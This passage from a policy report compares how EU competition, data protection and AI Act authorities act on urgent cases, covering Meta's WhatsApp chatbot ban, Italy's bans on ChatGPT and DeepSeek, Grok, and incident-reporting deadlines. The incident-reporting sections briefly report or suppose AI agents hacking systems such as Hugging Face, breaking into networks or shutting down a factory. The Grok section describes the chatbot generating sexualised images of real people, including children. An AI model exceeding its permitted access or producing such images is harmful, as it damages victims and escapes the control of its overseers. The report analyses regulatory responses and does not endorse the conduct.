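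B can also ask A to search Norda's offices on its behalf, under A's law. Italy's authority used this kind of help in 2016 and 2019. Directive 2019/1 lets B's officials take part in such a search and requires A to help collect a fine if Norda has too few assets in B. It also requires every national authority to have enough staff and money, the power to order interim measures on its own initiative, and the power to impose fines whose maximum is at least 10 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover. Member states had to put the directive into national law by February 2021.

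### Hotel bookings

Booking.com's contracts used to forbid hotels from offering rooms more cheaply anywhere else online. French hotel associations complained in July 2013, and several authorities opened cases. France, Italy and Sweden coordinated theirs, and on 21 April 2015 all three accepted the same commitments. Hotels could now charge less on rival booking sites, but Booking.com could still stop them from undercutting it on their own websites. Booking.com applied these terms throughout the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

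Germany's authority also considered the remaining restriction illegal. A hotel has little reason to cut its price on a rival site if it must then undercut its own website. In December 2015 the authority banned the clauses entirely in Germany.

Booking.com could have satisfied every authority by following the German rule everywhere, but it kept different contracts, so a hotel in Stockholm had less freedom over its prices than one in Hamburg. National parliaments added to the differences. France's banned all such clauses in August 2015, less than four months after the French authority had accepted some of them, and Italy's did the same in 2017. A German court overturned the German ban in 2019, and a higher court restored it in 2021. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the clauses were not a necessary part of running a booking site, so they did not automatically escape the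 ban on restrictive agreements.

The Commission could have ended the disagreement by taking over the cases, but instead it joined ten national authorities in surveying hotels in 2016. The authorities reported in April 2017 that both the partial and the full ban had generally led to wider price differences between booking sites. Most hotels that replied had still kept their prices the same across sites, and nearly half did not know that the clauses had changed. The authorities could compare the two remedies only because they had disagreed. Businesses see the drawbacks of such disagreement more clearly, and BusinessEurope's *EU Competition Policy Priorities for the Next Political Cycle* (2024) calls for more coherent application of the rules and more transparency about national decisions.

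### Amazon's marketplace

In the Amazon cases, the authorities divided the territory between them. In April 2019, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Amazon favoured sellers who paid for its warehousing and delivery service, for example by giving them easier access to the Prime label. In November 2020, the Commission opened a case on largely the same conduct, covering the whole EEA except Italy.

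Amazon challenged the exception in court. If the Commission had included Italy in its case, the Italian authority would have lost its power to act, and Amazon would have faced one decision instead of two. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge as inadmissible in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2023. A firm therefore has no right to a single Commission case that protects it from national ones.

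On 30 November 2021, almost 32 months after opening its case, Italy fined Amazon €1.13 billion and ordered it to give all sellers who met fair standards the same privileges. Sellers in the rest of the EEA had no binding decision until December 2022, when the Commission accepted Amazon's commitments to treat them equally. The two sets of obligations were compatible, but the Commission imposed no fine for similar conduct.

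Germany had meanwhile resolved a separate complaint about Amazon's contract terms for sellers within eight months. Amazon changed those terms worldwide in July 2019, although the German authority could have acted only for Germany.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In the most urgent of the three cases, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, began investigating in July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its dominant position by building its own chatbot, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. On 15 October Meta changed its terms for businesses to ban rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new chatbots, but those already on the service, such as ChatGPT and the Spanish assistant Luzia, had until 15 January 2026.

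AGCM interviewed OpenAI on 20 October, five days after the change to WhatsApp's terms, and Meta on 22 October (AGCM, 2025). On 25 November it widened its investigation and started a procedure for interim measures. Meta inspected the file, submitted written arguments and had a hearing. It argued that WhatsApp's systems could not handle the traffic from rival chatbots, but AGCM found that these chatbots sent less than 1 percent of the service's daily messages. On 22 December, 27 days after starting the procedure, AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the new terms.

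The July investigation probably saved AGCM weeks, because the authority already had a file on Meta and an argument that WhatsApp was dominant. AGCM also did not have to give the Commission the usual 30 days' notice.

The Commission opened its own case on 4 December for the rest of the EEA, which confined AGCM's powers to effects in Italy. *Meta sticks with AI chatbot ban, with carveout for Italy* (Hirst, 2026) reports that in January Meta told chatbot companies they could keep serving Italian phone numbers but no others. From 16 February, Meta charged them about €0.057 for each non-template AI reply in Italy, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. AGCM had made Meta suspend the ban but had not set a price for access.

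The Commission sent Meta its first formal objections on 9 February. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later replaced the ban in the other countries with a fee. The Commission then had to prepare a second set of objections, sent on 15 April, which argued that the fee had the same effect as the ban. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) dates the oral hearing to 5 May. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). That was 187 days after it opened its case.

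On 15 April the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in cooperation with AGCM, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). AGCM therefore lost its jurisdiction and announced on 8 June that it had dropped the case, as Armellini (2026) reported in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*. The Commission issued its order the next day.

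Having two authorities led to faster action in Italy, where users kept the rival chatbots during the seven weeks when Meta banned them in the rest of the EEA. Meta faced no conflicting orders, because it could use phone numbers to apply a different policy in each country. Coordination does not seem to have slowed the Commission, which spent most of its time on two rounds of objections, Meta's replies and a hearing. AGCM had applied essentially the same legal test in four weeks, but only for one country, and it did not have to judge the fee.

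Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and the investigation has no deadline. The Commission published the full text in October 2026. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, objects that no earlier Commission order on abuse of dominance had set a price of zero, and that the Commission did not say what fee would be lawful.

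| Case | First binding measure | Time taken | Next authority to act | Result of having several authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | France, Italy and Sweden, April 2015 | 21 months from the French complaint | Germany, 8 months later | Different rules in neighbouring countries |
| Amazon | Italy, November 2021 | Almost 32 months from the opening of the case | Commission, about a year later | Earlier protection in Italy, and a fine only there |
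| WhatsApp | Italy, December 2025 | 68 days from the new terms | Commission, 169 days later | Rival chatbots stayed available in Italy |

Only the WhatsApp figure is measured from when the conduct began. The Booking.com and Amazon figures understate the delay because both companies had used the disputed practices for some time before anyone complained or opened a case.

### Choosing where to file

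To escape a fine, a cartel member generally has to confess before the others, and being first with one authority does not guarantee being first with another. In June 2007 the logistics company DHL reported a freight cartel to the Commission, and the next month it sent a shorter application to the Italian authority. Another member, Schenker, applied in Italy that December and reported collusion in road freight, which the Italian authority thought DHL's filing had not covered. The Commission pursued only air freight, while the Italian authority took up road freight and gave Schenker immunity. In 2016 the Court of Justice accepted that each authority could treat the applications separately.

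Each competition authority keeps its own queue for cartel members seeking immunity, so filing everywhere quickly matters more to firms than finding a mild regulator. Directive 2019/1 made this easier. If a cartel affects more than three member states, a firm that has applied to the Commission can keep its place in each national queue by sending the authorities short summaries. They normally ask for a full application only if the Commission decides not to pursue the case. The directive also made national conditions for immunity more alike and gave more protection to employees who cooperate. It did not create a single queue, so a firm that overlooks a country can still lose its place there.

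Complainants can easily approach several authorities. The maker of the Poke chatbot and the company behind Luzia took part in the Italian WhatsApp case and, according to Business Reporter's *Meta subject to EU antitrust investigation over plan to block AI rivals*, also contacted the Commission. Their choice of forum got them a faster order and harmed only Meta. Meta could not choose its forum, and Italy acted even though the company's European headquarters are in Ireland.

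### A good record in slow cases

Observers usually consider this network the smoothest of the three. *Cooperation between National Competition Authorities* (2024) describes it as the most integrated competition enforcement network in the world. Five years after the system began, the Commission reported that authorities had rarely needed to discuss who should take a case and had resolved those discussions quickly. Its 2024 evaluation was also broadly positive. The Commission helps run the system it was evaluating, but competition law has had nothing like the long dispute over the Irish data protection authority.

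The main reason is probably that a reluctant home regulator cannot block the others. The incentives also differ from those in banking, because an authority that fines a foreign company usually raises money for its own treasury. This encourages authorities to act, but it might also lead several of them to pursue the same profitable target.

Competition cases are also easier to share. Many concern conduct that is years old, so spending two months deciding who will handle a case does little harm, whereas the bank authorities had only a weekend. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission ordered interim measures only once between 2004, when the current rules took effect, and the WhatsApp case. That order was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, and the paper attributes the rarity of such orders to the strict legal test. Even the WhatsApp case was only mildly urgent, since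 Meta gave existing chatbots three months' notice.

### Predictions for AI incidents

After an AI incident, the first order may well come from an authority that is already investigating the developer, even if another authority is better placed to act. If that order took four weeks, as AGCM's did, it would come soon enough to deal with a chatbot feature that harms users gradually, but an AI agent that breaks into company networks could do most of its damage in the first few days.

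Whether a national order benefits people in other countries would depend on how easily the developer can treat them differently. Amazon changed its seller terms worldwide, while Meta kept the rival chatbots available only to Italian phone numbers. Developers can often switch off a feature in one country just as easily, so they have little reason to apply an order elsewhere voluntarily if the feature earns money there.

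Developers can also change their products faster than regulators can write objections. When Meta replaced its ban with a fee, the Commission had to issue a second round of objections. AI companies release new model versions every few months, so an order against one version could be obsolete before it took effect. The Commission avoided this problem in June by ordering Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October, whatever policy it had adopted since. An order against a dangerous model could similarly require the developer to return to a version that regulators had already accepted.

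Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, no national authority could act first while the AI Office prepared its case, which was the advantage that helped most in the WhatsApp case. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators for AI systems, could still act against a product built on the model. A competition authority could share the developer's logs with its counterparts abroad, but only to enforce competition law, and many AI incidents would not break that law. National regulators that needed to act quickly would therefore probably use the urgent measures in data protection law.

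## Urgent data protection orders, including those against AI products

Article 66 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority act before the lead authority has decided. The best-known emergency orders against AI products did not rely on it, because the developers had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority.

### The emergency route

An urgent measure covers one country and lasts at most three months. The authority that orders it must promptly send the measure and the reasons for it to the other concerned authorities, the Board and the Commission (EDPB, 2021).

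An authority that wants the measure to last longer, or to apply in other countries, must ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. It must show that the firm is breaking the law and that the ordinary procedure would be too slow. The law presumes urgency if the lead authority has ignored a formal request for assistance. If the Board agrees, it instructs the lead authority, which issues the final order to the firm.

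An authority uses its ordinary powers against a firm without an EU establishment, so it faces no three-month limit and does not have to persuade the Board.

### Two requests to the Board

In April 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority moved against new WhatsApp terms on messages between businesses and their customers (Meyer, 2021, *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*). On 10 May it banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. On 7 June it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a final measure (Allen & Overy, *Outcomes of the EDPB's first urgent binding decision under GDPR*). An expert group discussed the request on 1 and 2 July, and the Board's staff then drafted a decision with alternative outcomes for the members to choose from, according to the minutes in EDPB's *52nd Plenary meeting* (2021).

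The members refused the request on 12 July, 35 days after Hamburg made it and 63 days after the ban. They thought it highly likely that Facebook was already using WhatsApp data for purposes such as security and product improvement. But WhatsApp's notices to users and the companies' written statements contradicted each other, so the Board could not be certain what Facebook was doing with the data. Only the Irish regulator, as lead authority, could investigate this fully. Hamburg had to prove an infringement from outside the company, and the companies' unclear statements weakened its case.

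Hamburg also failed to show urgency. The new terms had much the same problems as the old ones, and the Board held that adopting them was not enough to justify an emergency decision. Hamburg could not rely on the presumption of urgency either, because it had not shown that Ireland had ignored a formal request. The Board told Ireland to investigate as a priority. The German ban could not last beyond 10 August.

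Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, was better prepared in 2023. Meta was showing Facebook and Instagram users ads based on their behaviour and claimed that its contract with them, or its own legitimate interests, allowed this. The Board had already decided in December 2022 that the contract did not. The Irish regulator had then ordered Meta to comply and found that it had not shown compliance.

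| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since Norway's ban |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Norway bans the practice for three months, in Norway only | 0 |
| 7 August | Meta starts to incur fines of 1 million crowns a day | 24 |
| 26 September | Norway asks the Board for a ban across the European Economic Area | 74 |
| 27 October | The Board instructs Ireland to impose one within two weeks | 105 |
| 31 October | Ireland notifies Meta | 109 |
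| 10 November | Ireland adopts the final decision | 119 |

Ireland had also missed the deadline for answering a formal Norwegian request, so the presumption of urgency applied, according to EDPB (2023). The Board did not need that presumption, because it found a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Fouche reported for Reuters that about 250 million users were affected. The Norwegian measure was due to expire on 3 November, a week after the Board's vote.

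Rappler's *Facebook owner Meta faces EU ban targeted advertising* reported Meta's complaint that the Board had ignored a careful regulatory process, because Meta had already told the authorities it would ask users for consent. PPC Land's *EDPB takes unprecedented action against Meta* (2023) reported that Meta announced a paid version without advertising on 30 October. The ban covered two legal justifications for behavioural advertising, not the practice itself, so Meta could continue it under a third.

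The Board took about a month on each of these requests instead of two weeks, perhaps because the two-week period starts only when the file is complete. Norway succeeded mainly because the Irish regulator and the Board had already spent years deciding that Meta was breaking the law. Its 119 days do not include that time.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI did not notify Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante opened its case because of press reports, according to the decision that closed it, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It could act alone because OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment. Eight weeks earlier it had also acted alone to restrict Replika, a companion chatbot made by an American firm.

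| Date | Event | Days since the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | The bug exposes conversation titles | 0 |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish company | 4 |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy | 10 |
| 11 April 2023 | It suspends the ban and orders changes | 22 |
| 26 January 2024 | It formally accuses OpenAI of several infringements | 312 |
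| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment | 332 |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts a €15 million fine | 593 |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the fine | 1,094 |

OpenAI blocked access from Italy after the ban and restored it within a month. By then it had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training on their data and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The article criticizes the authorities' overall record but credits the ban with forcing these changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

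Other authorities opened investigations instead of copying the ban. In April 2023 the Board set up a task force to help them cooperate and share information on possible enforcement, according to Mondaq's *EDPB resolves dispute on Meta transfers and initiates ChatGPT task force*. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states were looking into ChatGPT by then or soon afterwards. The task force reported in May 2024 but offered only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still going on. It had no power to make decisions and did not lead to a joint order.

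In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The fine was the only final decision by any European authority on the launch of ChatGPT. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, given users too little information, and failed to check their ages or report a data breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

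### The annulled fine

Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine and the campaign on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that Italy no longer had the power to decide the case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion by the Board. If a firm sets up its main EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority of that country unless another authority has already made a final decision. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's establishment nearly nine months before the Garante adopted the fine.

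The Garante had sent Ireland the infringements that were continuing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected this division because judges would have to examine the merits of a case just to find out who was competent to decide it. It also noted that other authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and OpenAI had not asked it to annul the emergency ban of March 2023.

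Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that Ireland will take them over. The commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because Ireland had no connection with conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland cannot, nobody can punish that conduct. Under the Board's opinion, a transferred case continues under the new lead authority, which supports the first reading. But the opinion is not binding, and the commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

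On either reading, an authority that acts alone now risks losing its case if the company is recognised as established in another member state before the authority reaches a final decision. The Garante had 322 days between its ban and Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's establishment. A final decision within that time would have avoided the objection that decided the case.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls the outcome a structural weakness in European enforcement. The dates are weak evidence that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape the Garante. It set up the Irish company four days after the bug and six days before the ban, and companies rarely plan a foreign subsidiary that quickly. Ireland's recognition came 20 days after the formal accusations, but OpenAI may have applied for it much earlier. The judgment still gives the next developer a reason to time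 such a move. The law firm ADVANT Nctm already calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition "a strategic lever for risk management".

### DeepSeek and the wider task force

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, also had no EU establishment. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January. Two days later, having received an answer it considered wholly insufficient, the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's companies said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate, and the Italian ban was still in force in March 2026.

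The order covers DeepSeek's own service. It does not stop anyone in Italy from downloading one of the company's open models and running it on another computer, because no data then reaches DeepSeek.

In February 2025, the Board widened its ChatGPT task force and agreed to create a quick response team for urgent matters. About a dozen authorities have been investigating DeepSeek in parallel. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that if DeepSeek had an establishment recognised a month before one of these authorities fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other pending fine.

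### Ireland as the lead authority

The Irish regulator leads cases against both Meta and X. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta, without a formal order, to pause its plan to train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause covered the whole European Economic Area and took effect before training began.

On 7 May 2024, X began training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts without asking the Irish regulator to approve its plans. In August the regulator applied urgently to Ireland's High Court, the first time a lead authority had used such a power against an AI product. On 8 August, 93 days after the training began, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts for training. It later made the commitment permanent, and the case ended in September without a public ruling on whether the earlier training was lawful.

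The Irish authority then asked the Board for an opinion on AI models. As Gentile and Lynskey explain, any authority can request one on a matter of general application. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024, less than four months after the court case ended. It accepted that a developer might rely on its legitimate interests to train a model, but left national authorities to judge each case, so they could still disagree about the same company.

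In May 2025, after a pause of nearly a year, Meta resumed its plan to train AI on users' data, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the models' output. The Irish regulator let it proceed. Hamburg's authority opened an urgent procedure to protect German users, but dropped it the same month, after a court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. Hamburg concluded that an isolated German order was the wrong way to settle a disagreement between European authorities.

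The newest case involves X's AI agent, Grok Bot. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training models on information the agent had gathered about other people, and X confirmed that it had suspended this, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relayed a POLITICO report. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* also describes the halt as temporary. People whose information an agent collects may never have used the service and have no easy way to find out that it was collected. They are therefore unlikely to complain, and the regulator depends on what it learns from the company or the press.

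### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people, including children, in ordinary photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Anyone could see the results on X, so regulators did not need the developer's logs to identify the problem.

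This time authorities in several countries and fields of law acted within weeks of each other. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, in the second week of January, while European authorities opened investigations. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened one on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law by which it supervises the largest online platforms. The Irish data protection authority opened its own inquiry in February.

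xAI, which makes Grok, promised to restrict the tool, but the problem outlasted the promise. Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). That month Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had broken Canadian law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, as Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, reported.

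By 3 December, 311 days after opening its case, the Commission had not decided whether X had broken the existing rules. Meanwhile, the EU had passed a ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed the new rule or should have enforced the old ones.

She also identifies a gap in the old ones. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X's three reports never assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the platform, so a regulator relying on them would have had no warning about Grok's risks. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse images as low risk. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people.

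### Inside and outside the one-stop-shop

| Case | EU establishment | First effective step | Time taken | Area protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp data, 2021 | Ireland | Hamburg's ban | About four weeks after Hamburg first moved | Germany |
| Meta's advertising, 2023 | Ireland | Norway's ban, then Ireland's | 119 days from the first ban to the second | Norway, then the whole area |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | None recognised | Italy's ban | 10 days after the bug | Italy |
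| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Ireland | Pause agreed with Ireland | Before the training began | The whole area |
| Grok's training on posts, 2024 | Ireland | Undertaking to the Irish court | 93 days after the training began | The whole area |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | None | Italy's ban | 2 days after the first questions | Italy |

In the table, "the whole area" means the European Economic Area. The times are only a rough guide because they start at different points, but the fastest binding orders came from outside the one-stop-shop. No authority extended one of those orders to protect people elsewhere in Europe. The fastest protection for the whole area came from the lead authority, through negotiation or its national courts. The Irish regulator, which critics had long accused of delay, stopped Meta's training plan earlier than any emergency order could have, because Meta had told it about the plan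 and was willing to wait.

Freedom to act alone does not seem to be enough to make regulators act. Every authority in the area could have banned ChatGPT in March 2023, but only Italy's did. Italy also issued the early bans on Replika and DeepSeek. These bans may therefore have come quickly more because Italy's authority was willing to take risks than because there was no lead authority. Authorities that dislike the one-stop-shop sometimes avoid it in other ways. France, for example, has used older EU privacy rules on electronic communications, which keep a case in Paris but may mean a lower fine, according to Meyer.

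These are also the cases that made the news. Nobody has published a list of incidents where an authority considered an urgent order but decided against it, so the table makes regulators as a whole look faster than they probably are.

### The case against lone bans

An authority that acts within ten days has little time to check the facts, most of which the company holds. The Board refused to back Hamburg in 2021 partly because there was too little evidence. A ban in one country also divides the market. Italians lost ChatGPT for weeks while their neighbours kept it, and a company facing several such orders might have to run a different product in each country. *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (PPC Land, 2026) notes that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in 2025 that the GDPR had raised European firms' data costs by about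 20 percent compared with American ones. That estimate covers the whole law, and a few local bans must account for only a tiny part of it.

The urgency of the Italian ban on ChatGPT is open to question. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the Garante's other concerns, such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks, had existed since the product's launch four months earlier. The Board had told Hamburg that old problems carried over into new terms of service do not prove urgency, so it might well have refused to extend the Italian ban if Italy had needed to ask.

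Even so, the order produced results with little disruption. Italy suspended it after 12 days, and OpenAI made changes that the Garante had no power to impose outside Italy. The court that annulled the later fine did not examine whether the Garante's concerns were justified. Canadian regulators examined similar questions under their own law and found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

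The ban on DeepSeek is harder to use as an argument for regulators acting alone. It led to no negotiated changes, and people elsewhere in Europe could still use the service on its original terms. A short national ban seems to work best against a developer that wants to return to the market and can meet the regulator's demands within weeks.

### After the next AI incident

If a developer without an EU establishment causes visible harm, the record suggests that one national authority, quite possibly Italy's, would issue an order within about two weeks. Other authorities would open investigations and exchange information through the task force. People outside that authority's country would be protected only if the developer changed the product everywhere or their own regulators issued orders too.

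Ireland's data protection regulator now oversees OpenAI, Meta and X, so in an incident involving one of them, the first question would be whether it could persuade the company to stop. It has obtained a pause or suspension in each of the AI training cases described here, but a company can postpone training at little immediate cost. Withdrawing a popular model that is already earning money would be a much larger concession, and neither Meta nor X has had to make one.

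If Ireland did not act, another authority could immediately ban the conduct locally, but extending the ban would probably take more than two months because a formal request gives Ireland a month to answer and the Board has taken about another month to decide. An authority should therefore send a formal request on the first day instead of the usual voluntary one, so that a failure to reply counts as evidence of urgency. It would still have to prove an infringement. Norway could point to earlier decisions, but in a new kind of AI incident an authority would, like Hamburg's, have strong suspicions and no access to the company's systems.

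Any fine would come much later and might be overturned. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that the company had broken the law. The privacy group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of its fines against large companies. An order or undertaking in the first weeks is therefore likely to change a developer's behaviour more than the final decision does.

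Data protection orders also apply only when an AI system processes personal data. A regulator could use one against an agent that copies customer records from a hacked company, but an agent that shuts down a factory's control system might not process any personal data. Data protection authorities, which have acted fastest against AI products, would then have no power over it.

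## Reporting rules and deadlines for AI incidents

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not an AI system handles personal data, so it could cover an agent that shuts down a factory. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, mainly by postponing some duties and giving the European Commission a larger share of enforcement. The account below follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

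### Who enforces what

The AI Office is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

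The July amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for systems in regulated products such as medical devices, for systems that help run critical infrastructure, and for some systems used by banks, courts, police and border authorities.

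National market surveillance authorities supervise the other AI systems, such as an agent that a small company builds on somebody else's model. Each country had to name one of these authorities as its single contact point by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin.

The missing contact points have mattered more since the amendments. If a national authority suspects a system that only the AI Office may supervise, it has to go through the contact point to ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, compared with one month for a formal request between data protection authorities.

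Two other bodies, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel, have advisory roles. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model. Unlike the European Data Protection Board, the AI Board cannot issue binding decisions. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts who can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to.

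The Office therefore has to monitor the developers of general-purpose models, supervise many of their products and support 27 sets of national authorities. The Act sets no minimum number of staff. It lets the Office appoint outside experts, borrow investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them, and make a company that broke the rules on AI systems pay for the investigation. By August 2028 the Commission must assess whether the Office needs more powers and resources.

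### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these four results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

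The word "irreversible" excludes many incidents. If an agent disables a power company's control room for two days before engineers restore it, the disruption is serious, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it wasn't irreversible.

The definition also leaves out cyberattacks that cause none of these results. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report that its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Act also doesn't apply to research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

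The Commission's draft guidance defines malfunctions broadly, with examples that include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms, so near misses are excluded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate between people who want companies to report every incident and near miss and people who worry that authorities would struggle to review so many reports.

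### Two duties to report

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days, so the specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. A developer that does not sign must find another adequate way to show the Commission that it complies.

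Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Their providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred.

| | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
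| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Authority in the country of the incident, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Duty applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the deadlines in the Code. A signatory's report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and what the developer has done or plans to do. The signatory must keep the records for five years. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls this part of the Code the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It notes the Code's premise that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely after the fact, so developers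 have to keep logs continuously. The Commission has also published a report template. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 73 has some practical rules that the reporting duty for models lacks. The provider must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and must immediately notify the Commission. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that reports on models and on systems reach different parts of the EU and that nobody is required to combine them. This criticism is partly fair, although the Commission should in principle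 learn of both kinds.

The reporting duty for high-risk systems has little effect yet. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a provider can plausibly say it has no high-risk system to report on. The duty for models already applies, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

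According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the 2026 amendments kept the same deadlines, but companies now report directly to the AI Office about high-risk systems that it supervises. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The amended article does not give the same right to countries where people were harmed. If the developer is outside the EU, the first national authority the Office informs could therefore be in a country where no one was harmed.

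### Three American states

Most frontier developers are in the United States, where no federal law clearly requires them to report an agent that breaks out. Three states have reporting laws for frontier developers. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027 and set a 72-hour deadline.

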